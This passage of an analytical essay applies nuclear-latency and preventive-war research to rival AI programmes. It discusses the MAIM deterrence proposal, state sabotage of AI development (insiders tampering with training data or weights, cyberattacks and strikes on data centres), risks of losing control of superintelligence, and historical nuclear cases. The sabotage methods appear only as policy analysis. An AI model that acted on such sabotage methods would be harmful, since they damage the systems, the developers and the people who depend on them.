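Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have built models that are closer to the nuclear case. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), one state has a new military technology and its rival may acquire it. War becomes more likely as the shift in power gets larger, likelier and more durable, which correspond to $D$, $q$ and $w$ above. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state can invest in a bomb over many periods, and its opponent has only imperfect intelligence about its efforts and progress. While the opponent thinks the bomb is far off, it can tolerate the programme because it can still attack later. It has reason to attack once it believes the bomb is close.

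A rising state that would never build the weapon is much safer if its opponent can wait. With $p = 0.3$ and $D = 0.5$ as before, an opponent that puts $q$ at 70% attacks in the two-period model, and three times in ten it attacks such a state. If the opponent could see conversion begin and still had time to strike, it would attack only states that were actually converting.

Latent capability weakens this protection because its purpose, or at least its effect, is to shorten the last step. With uranium, an opponent can at least use breakout time to estimate how short that step is. A government applying Bas and Coe's logic to a rival's AI programme would have to estimate how close the programme was to a goal that nobody has defined precisely, and could err in either direction.

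### Sabotage as the normal state of affairs

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it could produce weapons that give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance by locating every nuclear submarine or stopping every missile. In the model, $D$ would be about as large as it can be, and the effect might be permanent.

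"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that states will not let a rival achieve dominance through AI. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for it should expect others to sabotage the effort, and this expectation should deter the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position, which only needs to be recognised and kept stable.

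In this account, peaceful intentions would not protect a state building a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it becomes powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival, and if it loses control, it endangers everyone, including itself. The danger of losing control doesn't depend on $q$, because even a well-meaning developer can have an accident. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop even a project whose purpose they trust completely, which is a stronger claim than any in the nuclear version.

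Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. On the lowest rung, spies read a developer's messages and learn how its projects are organised. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders could tamper with training data or weights, and hackers could make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, the cause would be easier to hide. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missiles or bombs against data centres, and finally broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and that defence is close to hopeless. Building a very large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the operator would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff.

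Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers, and propose inspections so that rivals can identify them. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger the population. But they write too that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence, and that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project unacceptably risky. On that account, some of the companies that sell AI to the public are already running projects that could be targeted, and the rival government least tolerant of risk sets the limit. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but they would also give an attacker less to lose, which in the model lowers the threshold for striking.

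*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reached a similar prediction earlier, starting from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. It shows that these assumptions also give China and Russia a reason to attack first. An adversary would refrain only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. The argument depends on a sudden leap in capability that also defeats nuclear deterrence. If capability grows gradually, other states can build their own systems, stay roughly level, and have much less reason to attack. Ordinary commercial progress in AI has so far looked more like this gradual case.

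### Telling a dangerous project from a profitable one

Rivals can sabotage only the projects they know about, and can spare harmless ones only if they recognise them as harmless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison argue, among other differences, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that its development is fast and uncertain. All of these make the opponent's information in Bas and Coe's model less clear.

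Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy, the combination that Vaynman and Volpe found most favourable to arms control. This is plausible for a secret government laboratory, but much less so for companies that develop frontier models and sell them to millions of customers, often on chips rented from the same cloud providers. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, shares Hickey's doubt that outside signals alone can show what computing is used for, though he has some hope for checks built into hardware and software.

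Hendrycks and colleagues reply that espionage is easy, since a previously unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If so, rivals may know much more than they can learn from satellites. But spies may find out what a company is doing and still not know how far along it is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could see the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead.

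Deterrence also needs a red line, so that a state knows what will provoke an attack and can avoid it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes its ladder of responses much more clearly than the acts that would trigger them. The best candidate for a trigger is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Rendall and colleagues also think that preventive war would be especially likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. They add that the world is arguably in the early stages of this process already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. These agents are also commercial products. The red line would therefore depend on the degree of automation inside a private company, and a rival might not learn that the company had crossed it until too late. David Abecassis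 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in April 2025 that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

Brundage thinks threatening force against a country that has broken a well-defined safety standard is defensible in extreme cases, and he distinguishes this from attacking a country when no standard exists. Making such threats would require an agreement that does not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think their arrangement could work without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as every state understands the situation.

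In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree sharply about whether more speed would help. Kreps thinks the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have or intend, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks racing makes companies and governments careless, with consequences that grow as the systems improve. Kreps's argument relies heavily on openness, because a fast but secret race would give rivals less time to watch and wait. In Bas and Coe's model, honest states are spared from attack because their rivals watch and wait.

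### Hitting a programme that is spread out

Even if a government decided to attack, it might not achieve much. A developer can divide its compute among many sites, some of them in allied countries, and keep copies of its weights. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would suffice. Since a major American data centre takes about two years to build, destroying one might gain the attacker only about two years, after which it would have to attack again. In the model, only delaying the rival makes an attack less beneficial, because it protects the declining state for only part of the second period.

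The best answer to this objection is Mueller's list of targets, which includes data centres, laboratories, chip factories, power stations, transmission lines, the models themselves, and the people who work on them. A defender has to protect all of them and pay for that protection in advance, while an attacker can look for the weakest point. Spreading out the data centres does little to protect a chip factory on which they all depend. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that the most advanced development still needs large concentrations of chips, though they allow that this may change. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to bring superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware. If that happens, sabotage would become a less effective way to cause delay each year, and a government that believed it could work would have a reason to act early.

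### Whether AI could cancel nuclear retaliation

Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that AI would shift power enough to cause it between nuclear states. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the main effect of nuclear weapons would survive even superintelligence. A state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however rich or well armed the attacker is. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so even a very capable system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as using decoys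 or choosing routes at random.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment reached a similar view in an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. They went through the parts of a nuclear force one at a time:

- **Submarines.** AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but there are tens of millions of square miles of ocean to search. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be ruinous.
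- **Missiles on trucks.** Here AI has a better chance, because it can sort through satellite images and greatly reduce the area to search. Defenders can respond with decoys, or by hanging netting over roads.
- **Missile defence.** Winter-Levy cited a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.
- **Command networks.** They were least certain about cyberattacks on the systems that transmit orders. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and British submarines carry sealed instructions in case the government has been destroyed.

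If they are right, AI would shift power between nuclear states much less than MAIM assumes. Nuclear weapons also make a preventive war more damaging to the attacker. In the condition $wqD > p + c$, nuclear retaliation makes $c$ so large that hardly any value of $q$ would justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues accept much of this. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", a phrase that fairly describes running a commercial data centre. They also expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now.

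Their worry rests more on how governments behave in crises than on calm calculation. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw a decisive shift coming might take a similar risk. They also object to Fearon's doubts about whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, because being hard to conceive of doesn't make something improbable. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might hope to keep its strike limited, on the theory that the victim would not start a nuclear war over some destroyed buildings. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also allow an exception, that countermeasures might come too late if AI capability rose very quickly. For part of the Cold War the United States was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

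Hendrycks and colleagues also reply that a state could achieve "subnuclear dominance", subduing its rivals without disabling their nuclear forces. It might do this with something like a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. Fearon thinks a nuclear state could resist such pressure on anything it cared about enough by threatening escalation. That seems right when the state's survival is at stake, but the threat would protect smaller interests less well because it would be harder to believe.

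Leaders have to decide before any of this is settled, and Mueller argues that their beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts. Those beliefs could make them less likely to attack. Chinese leaders, he suggests, might be content to let Americans develop the most advanced AI first and then copy it, in which case they would prefer espionage to attack. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company, so private ownership, which the previous section gave as a reason to discount a developer's promises, also lowers $q$. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing for superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story that it is. They warn that China may start racing if the story becomes widely accepted.

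States without nuclear weapons lack this protection. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from them, so a non-nuclear neighbour of an AI power faces a larger shift in power than a nuclear one does. Attacking a data centre in a non-nuclear state is also less dangerous, unless a nuclear ally would retaliate. Mueller notes that in a war that started over something else, such as Taiwan, an attacker could target AI sites to coerce its enemy or weaken its economy. The builder's intentions would hardly matter in such a war.

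## Statistical studies of nuclear latency

A rival has a reason to attack a growing civilian programme because of Fearon's commitment problem, and a reason to wait according to Bas and Coe's models. The historical record can help show which rivals usually do. More than thirty countries have had plants that could make material for nuclear weapons, and most never built any. Political scientists have compared these countries with others to see whether the capability brought safety, concessions or trouble.

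### Which countries count

A comparison needs a list of latent states, but for a long time researchers could not agree on one, and their counts ranged from five countries to 69. In *Almost Nuclear*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) traced this range to differences in what researchers had counted. Some had added up general indicators of industry and science. One such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score in 2001, although none of them could make material for a bomb. The engineers who counted five included only countries with large fuel plants.

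In their Nuclear Latency dataset, Fuhrmann and Tkach count a country as latent if it has a plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent reactor fuel, which means chemically separating out the plutonium. States make bombs from enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting either is the hardest step towards a weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach searched the records of the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, for the years 1939 to 2012, and accepted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. At the peak in 1987, 22 countries were running 99 plants between them. A later version of the dataset has 253 entries. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), the book that grew out of this work, Fuhrmann counts about 250 sites in 33 countries.

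The dataset also gives each plant's dates and size, whether it served a military purpose, whether work on it began in secret, whether another state helped, and whether nuclear safeguards covered it. The safeguards entry can mislead because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not visit every plant on its list and has usually left out American plants to save money.

The simplest measure treats any country with at least one working plant as latent, so a laboratory that could separate only a little plutonium counts as much as a commercial enrichment plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach admitted this was a strong assumption. Fuhrmann's later work separates partial latency, where a country makes less than a bomb's worth of material in a laboratory, from full latency, where a pilot or commercial plant could make enough for at least one bomb. In *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, Smith and Spaniel (2018) estimate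 nuclear proficiency, which cannot be observed directly, from many indicators instead of setting a threshold. They also show how other researchers can account for the error in the estimate.

### Does latency keep a country safe?

Fuhrmann and Tkach applied their data to militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found that latent states were less likely to be targets. This evidence, which they called preliminary, suggested that a country might get some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without building one.

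Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using a different research design and looking at violent disputes, they found no significant relationship between latency and being a target. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". From this they argued that fears that the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme would strengthen Iran's influence were exaggerated.

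The two results on deterrence conflict less than they seem to. "No significant relationship" means that the estimated effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, which can happen even if latency has a modest protective effect. However, the protective effect appeared in the study of disputes in general, while no significant effect appeared in the study of violent ones. This is odd, because if latency deters by raising the possibility that an attacked country will build a bomb, it should deter serious attacks best. No government would build a bomb over a trivial one. The standard list of militarised disputes includes a January 2006 incident in which Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace, which Japan's enrichment technology could hardly have deterred. Something other than the choice of outcome, probably the research designs, must account for part of the difference.

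Sobek, Foster and Robison studied weapons programmes, a narrower category than latency. They found that the risk of militarised conflict rises as a state approaches a bomb. They explain this much as Fearon would, arguing that opponents want to settle their grievances by force while they still have the advantage. A state with a weapons programme has already decided to seek a bomb, which a merely latent state has not, so this finding provides little evidence about a country that enriches uranium only for power stations.

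Outsiders can also respond to a latent state with offers of cooperation. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) studies American cooperative overtures to latent states as an outcome. Its argument starts from the doubt that dual-use plants create about a country's intentions, the same doubt that drives the security dilemma.

### Which programmes other states attack

Disputes can be about anything, so a study of them may miss the reaction that matters most here, an attack on the nuclear program itself. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested what made this more likely.

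Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme if the two countries had an earlier violent conflict, if the country with the programme had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign policies differed widely. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not discourage attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they believe that a particular country's bomb would be a major threat to them.

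The estimate for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test it on new cases. The effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. If the estimate is a logit coefficient, as is common for yes-or-no outcomes, a history of violence multiplies the odds of an attack or a serious plan for one by about 17, with an interval from 2.4 to 124. Such attacks are so rare that the odds may be low even after a very large increase.

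This result favours Walt's view of threat over Mearsheimer's. If capability alone mattered, attackers would target the largest or most advanced programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks depended heavily on the quality of the relationship between the two states. The result is less reassuring for a country whose neighbour already distrusts it, because good behaviour now cannot undo an earlier war.

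### Restraint

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of his 2024 book, Fuhrmann asks when latency works. He thinks earlier researchers, himself included, were wrong to ask whether it works.

He describes three ways in which a country without a bomb can use the possibility of one. It can threaten to build nuclear weapons if others mistreat it, threaten to build a bomb during a war and use it, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. Each has weaknesses. The punishment would come late, so an attacker may hope to win or to destroy the country's nuclear plants first. Building a bomb would cost the defender a great deal, so its enemies may not believe the threat. The attempt may also frighten rivals into attacking.

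Fuhrmann argues that latency helps a country only when it has working enrichment or reprocessing plants that others know about, the stakes are high, and, in most cases, it shows restraint. Restraint means convincing others that it will not build a bomb unless someone attacks or threatens it. A threat to arm if provoked is useless against an opponent who expects the country to build a bomb anyway. A country can show restraint by joining and obeying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brings inspections, and by not working on explosives or preparing a test site. Fuhrmann calls such agreements an imperfect guide to intentions.

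To test this, he took pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and measured how closely their foreign policies matched, using votes at the United Nations. He then looked at what happened after one of the two became latent. The method, difference in differences, compares the change in those pairs with the change in similar pairs where neither state became latent:

$$\text{effect} = \left(Y^{L}_{\text{after}} - Y^{L}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(Y^{N}_{\text{after}} - Y^{N}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

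$Y$ is the similarity of the two foreign policies, $L$ marks the pairs with a newly latent state, and $N$ marks the comparison pairs. If similarity rises by three points in the $L$ pairs and falls by two in the $N$ pairs, the estimated effect is five points. Subtracting the change in the $N$ pairs removes the effect of anything that influenced all pairs equally, such as the end of the Cold War. Before the comparison, matching and weighting make the two groups resemble each other on measured characteristics.

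The rivals' foreign policies became 8% to 12% more alike for at least the first six years when the newly latent state showed restraint, and 10% to 32% less alike when it was racing for a bomb.

United Nations votes are only distantly related to war, but his findings on other outcomes are mostly similar. Restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. The United States eventually stationed more troops in restrained latent states that were its allies. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. The chapter *Reaping Rewards* also tests the effect on fatal military disputes.

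If these estimates are right, the same plants had opposite effects depending on what their owner meant to do with them, so intentions matter to rivals. The estimates call for caution because Fuhrmann classified programmes by what governments were doing, often using documents that became public decades later, whereas a rival has to judge at the time. He also says that countries vary widely in how they see the same programme, and that some Israeli officials have read Iran's intentions differently from Benjamin Netanyahu. For this reason, he came to regard the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

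The other reason is that a government may race for a bomb because relations with its rival are collapsing. Difference in differences assumes that, without latency, the two groups of pairs of countries would have changed in the same way. If relations were already getting worse, the method wrongly attributes that decline to the plants.

### How much capability gives the most leverage

A country that wants concessions, rather than to be left alone, has to persuade another government to give something up, which strategists call compellence. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) examines countries that used the threat of building a bomb to bargain with the United States. He finds that the threat works best at a moderate level of latency, an argument he later developed in the book *Leveraging Latency*.

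Volpe argues that a country can't credibly threaten to build a bomb if it has too little nuclear capability, or credibly promise not to build one if it has too much, in which case Washington has no reason to make concessions in return for the promise. In his account, a country has too much once it can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, because others then see the bomb as inevitable. His evidence comes from comparing episodes of bargaining, so it shows a pattern but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

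Fuhrmann, by contrast, predicts that being closer to a bomb generally brings more influence. He agrees that promises get harder to believe as capability grows, but he thinks that treaties and visible restraint can make up for much of this. How far they disagree depends on how quickly trust disappears, as a crude model shows. Let $x$ be a country's capability, from 0 for none to 1 for everything short of a finished bomb, and let it also be the chance that others believe the threat. Suppose the chance that they believe the promise is $1 - x^k$, where a larger $k$ means that trust lasts longer. Leverage needs both:

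$$\text{leverage} = x\,(1 - x^k)$$

With $k = 1$, leverage peaks at 0.25, when capability is 0.5. With $k = 5$, it peaks at 0.58, when capability is 0.7. Volpe's sweet spot exists in both cases, but good reassurance moves it closer to the bomb. Below the peak, a country's influence grows with its capability, as Fuhrmann predicts.

Volpe studies what a weaker state can extract from Washington, while Fuhrmann mostly studies how rivals behave. They largely agree about American allies. As an ally's capability matures, the United States tends to strengthen its defence commitment. Fuhrmann interprets this as an effort to reassure the ally so that it does not build a bomb.

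### Why the estimates are fragile

Governments that feel threatened have more reason to want an enrichment plant, and they would have had more disputes anyway. This can badly distort comparisons between countries with and without latency. Even if latency halved every country's yearly risk of a dispute, latent countries could still have a higher rate of disputes than others because more of them were threatened to begin with.

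| | Threatened countries | Safe countries | All countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with latency | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Yearly risk of a dispute without latency | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Yearly risk of a dispute with latency | 10% | 2% | 9% |

In the example, latency halves every country's risk of a dispute, but a researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that it raises the risk slightly, because most of the latent countries are threatened. Comparing threatened countries only with one another would show the true effect, but researchers have to estimate threat from things like past wars and alliances, which capture only part of what leaders feared.

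The bias can also run the other way. Many latent states, such as Japan and West Germany, have been American allies, and American protection may have kept them out of conflict. A study that does not fully account for this will attribute some of the alliance's effect to their enrichment plants. Because the two biases push in opposite directions, researchers cannot correct for them by simply raising or lowering the estimates.

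Attacks are also hard to study because there have been so few. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data contain 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. If 12 of the 18 cases had involved states racing for a bomb and six had involved restrained states, with equal programme-years in each group, the rate of such cases would be twice as high for the racing states. But the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 0.75 to 5.3, so the data could not rule out that restraint made no difference. The interval would be wider still if several cases involved the same pair of enemies, since those cases would not be independent.

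Secret plants also add some error. Fuhrmann says he cannot be certain that his list is complete, especially for recent years, although declassified documents make him more confident about earlier decades. Omissions of secret plants are unlikely to be random, since governments that hide plants probably have more reason to do so than those that don't.

### What would have to hold for AI

Nobody has a comparable dataset for AI. When an audience member asked Fuhrmann about AI in December 2024, he said that the data were scarce and the technology kept changing, and he would not give a definitive answer. He did say that any technology that makes a state less confident that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons is probably destabilising.

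To apply these results to AI, researchers would first need something to count. Enrichment and reprocessing plants work well as a measure of nuclear latency because a bomb programme needs one or the other and most industrial economies have neither. Data centres are a poor substitute because countries also use them for ordinary services such as banking and film streaming. An index of engineers, electricity and servers would mostly measure wealth, and might overrate some countries, as happened when Colombia received a top score for nuclear capability. The number of advanced chips in a country is a better start. The other variables in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset would transfer fairly easily: the date a site opened, whether the armed forces were involved, whether work began in secret, and whether another state helped to build it.

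A similar study of frontier AI would also need enough countries to compare. Fuhrmann could study what happens when a state becomes nuclear-latent because dozens have done so over seven decades. Most AI compute is in the United States, so very few countries would cross any high threshold. A lower threshold would add cases, but they would be countries whose AI capability raises little concern. Yearly data can track centrifuge programs, because the countries that succeeded took an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and 15 to build a large one, but AI capability can change a great deal between one year's United Nations votes and the next.

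The finding on restraint matters most for commercial AI, but it may be the hardest to transfer. In the nuclear cases, restraint means not taking recognisable steps that have little civilian purpose, such as testing explosives. For a similar result to hold for AI, there would have to be an equally recognisable step between commercial and military use, and a government would have to be able to show that it had not taken it. The same is true for a threat to arm if provoked. A state whose army already uses the best commercial models is no longer holding those models back, so it cannot threaten to adopt them.

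The results on attacks come mainly from countries that did not have nuclear weapons at the time. China and the United States could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the results are a doubtful guide to how either would treat the other's data centres. They may be a better guide for data centres in smaller countries, but even there they could understate how often AI will be attacked. Fuhrmann argues that governments hesitate to bomb a working nuclear plant partly because it might release radioactive contamination, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear power stations that could cause severe civilian losses in this way. Bombing a data centre releases no radiation. However, some of what protects nuclear programmes also protects AI, because an attacker cannot destroy the knowledge of how to rebuild.

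Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about past violence is the most likely to apply to AI, because it concerns the relationship between two countries and does not depend on what nuclear technology can do. If it does apply, attacks on AI sites would probably occur mainly between countries that have already fought each other, and that history would matter more than the size of the AI programme.

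## Case histories of civilian nuclear programmes and their neighbours

Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Argentina and Iran have all acquired some of the plants or skills needed to build a bomb, and other states have responded with anything from diplomatic complaints to war. Case histories show the order of events, which statistical studies can obscure by reducing each country to a few numbers. The order matters because hostility between neighbours can cause a nuclear programme as well as result from one.

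### Japan's plutonium

Japan owns more separated plutonium than any other country without nuclear weapons, with 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, 9.9 tonnes were in Japan and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to work with than plutonium made for weapons, but the US Department of Energy concluded in the 1990s that a state could still build an effective bomb from it.

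Japan Nuclear Fuel has been building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, since 1993. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of separated plutonium. It was still under construction in 2025, according to the Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*. An enrichment plant on the same site has a planned capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year, enough for about ten large reactors, but it has mostly run far below that.

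Japan reprocesses spent nuclear fuel with American permission. Much of its fuel came from American suppliers or passed through reactors of American origin, which gives the United States a legal say over reprocessing. In 1977 the Carter administration, which opposed reprocessing in general, held up the start of a plant at Tokai until Japan accepted limits on its use. An agreement that took effect in 1988 gave American consent in advance for 30 years, so Japan no longer had to ask case by case. The agreement has stayed in force since that term ended in 2018, but either government can now end it with six months' notice.

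Japanese governments have tried to show that their country's plutonium is for power stations. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) notes that all nuclear material in the country is subject to IAEA safeguards. An earlier edition (Cabinet Office, 2025) adds that Japan has published its holdings since 1994, has a policy of keeping no plutonium without a specific purpose, and promised in 2018 to reduce its stock.

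Japan's total plutonium stockpile has shrunk slowly. It stood at 45.7 tonnes at the end of 2018 (Japan Times, 2019) and fell by less than 3% over the next seven years. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the industry neither to separate nor to use any plutonium in the year to March 2026, and the small decrease it reported, about 0.05 tonnes, came from radioactive decay. The amount held in Japan rose by 1.3 tonnes, or 15%, in 2025 because a utility brought fuel home from France to burn in its reactors. An outsider who tracked only that figure could have mistaken a step towards using up the plutonium for a build-up. Matsukubo, writing for a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, complains in the commentary *Reference Material* that the published figures have become less detailed since 2022.

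China has objected to the stock for years. In February 2014 its foreign ministry said it was gravely concerned that Japan still had several hundred kilograms of research plutonium from the Cold War, much of it weapons-grade. The next month Japan agreed to send this plutonium to the United States. In 2015 a Chinese ambassador told a United Nations committee that the plutonium in Japan would be enough for 1,350 warheads. But China has not threatened the plants. Attacking them would mean attacking an American ally that hosts about 50,000 American troops.

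### South Korea's argument for equal treatment

South Korea has mostly reacted to Japan's plants by asking Washington for the same permission. Its record is more troubling than Japan's. In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee ran a secret weapons programme, which he largely gave up under American pressure. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. They had reported neither experiment to the IAEA. The agency's director expressed serious concern, but its board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

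North Korea has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, and in recent polls about 70% of South Koreans have said that their country should have some. Others think a bomb would bring sanctions and might end South Korea's alliance with the United States. Some of them favour latency as a compromise, usually with Japan as the model.

South Korea's government describes its aims as commercial. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support "procedures that would lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't launches consultative body on uranium, nuclear rights ahead of U.S. negotiations* (2026). The current agreement allows enrichment below 20% only with written American approval, which South Korea has never requested. Talks began in June 2026. In The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*, a foreign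 ministry spokesman said that the enrichment request was purely civilian and that South Korea's planned nuclear-powered submarines would need a separate agreement.

In July the United States signed a deal that might allow uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, which has no working power reactor. South Korea has 26, and The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) called this inconsistent. The terms are stricter than the complaint suggests. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception* explains that an American company would build and run any Saudi plant, and that Saudi Arabia may not pursue enrichment for ten years if a two-year study finds it unviable. Seoul, by contrast, wants to run its own plants. In October an American official saw scope for cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle but said that many issues remained, according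 to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

An enrichment plant that satisfied the foreign ministry would also satisfy those who want a latent weapons capability, so inspectors could not tell from the plant which group had persuaded the government to build it.

### Brazil and Argentina open their plants to each other

Brazil and Argentina had competed for influence in South America since independence, and from the 1950s they competed in nuclear technology. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory, and generals governed both countries for much of the 1970s. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at a plant it had secretly built at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The Brazilian navy was secretly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium, and President José Sarney announced its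 success in 1987. Brazil's air force had also dug a shaft about 300 metres deep at a remote base, and the shaft looked suitable for an underground nuclear test.

The two governments had strong grounds to suspect each other. But each told the other about its enrichment programme shortly before announcing it publicly, and neither tried to stop its rival.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil had started to improve earlier, in 1979, when they and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river. In 1980, while both still had military governments, Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Brazil represented Argentina's interests in London during the Falklands War of 1982. After civilians returned to office, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, the presidents began visiting each other's enrichment sites. In 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil ceremonially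 closed his country's nuclear test shaft by throwing in a shovelful of lime.

Formal inspection came last, under a treaty of July 1991 that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants to the agency. Inspectors from each country then check the other's sites by measuring material, taking samples, sealing containers and comparing the results with the declared accounts. In December 1991 the two countries agreed that the IAEA would also verify the material, so that others did not have to rely on two neighbours vouching for each other.

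Argentina and Brazil had both claimed the right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for jobs such as excavation. Their 1991 treaty also bans these explosions, because nobody can technically distinguish a device built for them from a bomb. Enrichment remained legal because inspectors can measure how far an operator has enriched uranium.

ABACC did not create the trust between Argentina and Brazil, which had been growing for twelve years, but it let later governments check on each other after the presidents who had become friends left office. Brazil still enriches uranium and is working on a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it argued with the IAEA over panels that hid its centrifuges from inspectors, and it has not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which allows stricter inspections. Argentina has shown little alarm. However, neither country was very close to a bomb in the 1980s,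 so the case is weaker evidence of how rivals would respond to a programme as advanced as Japan's.

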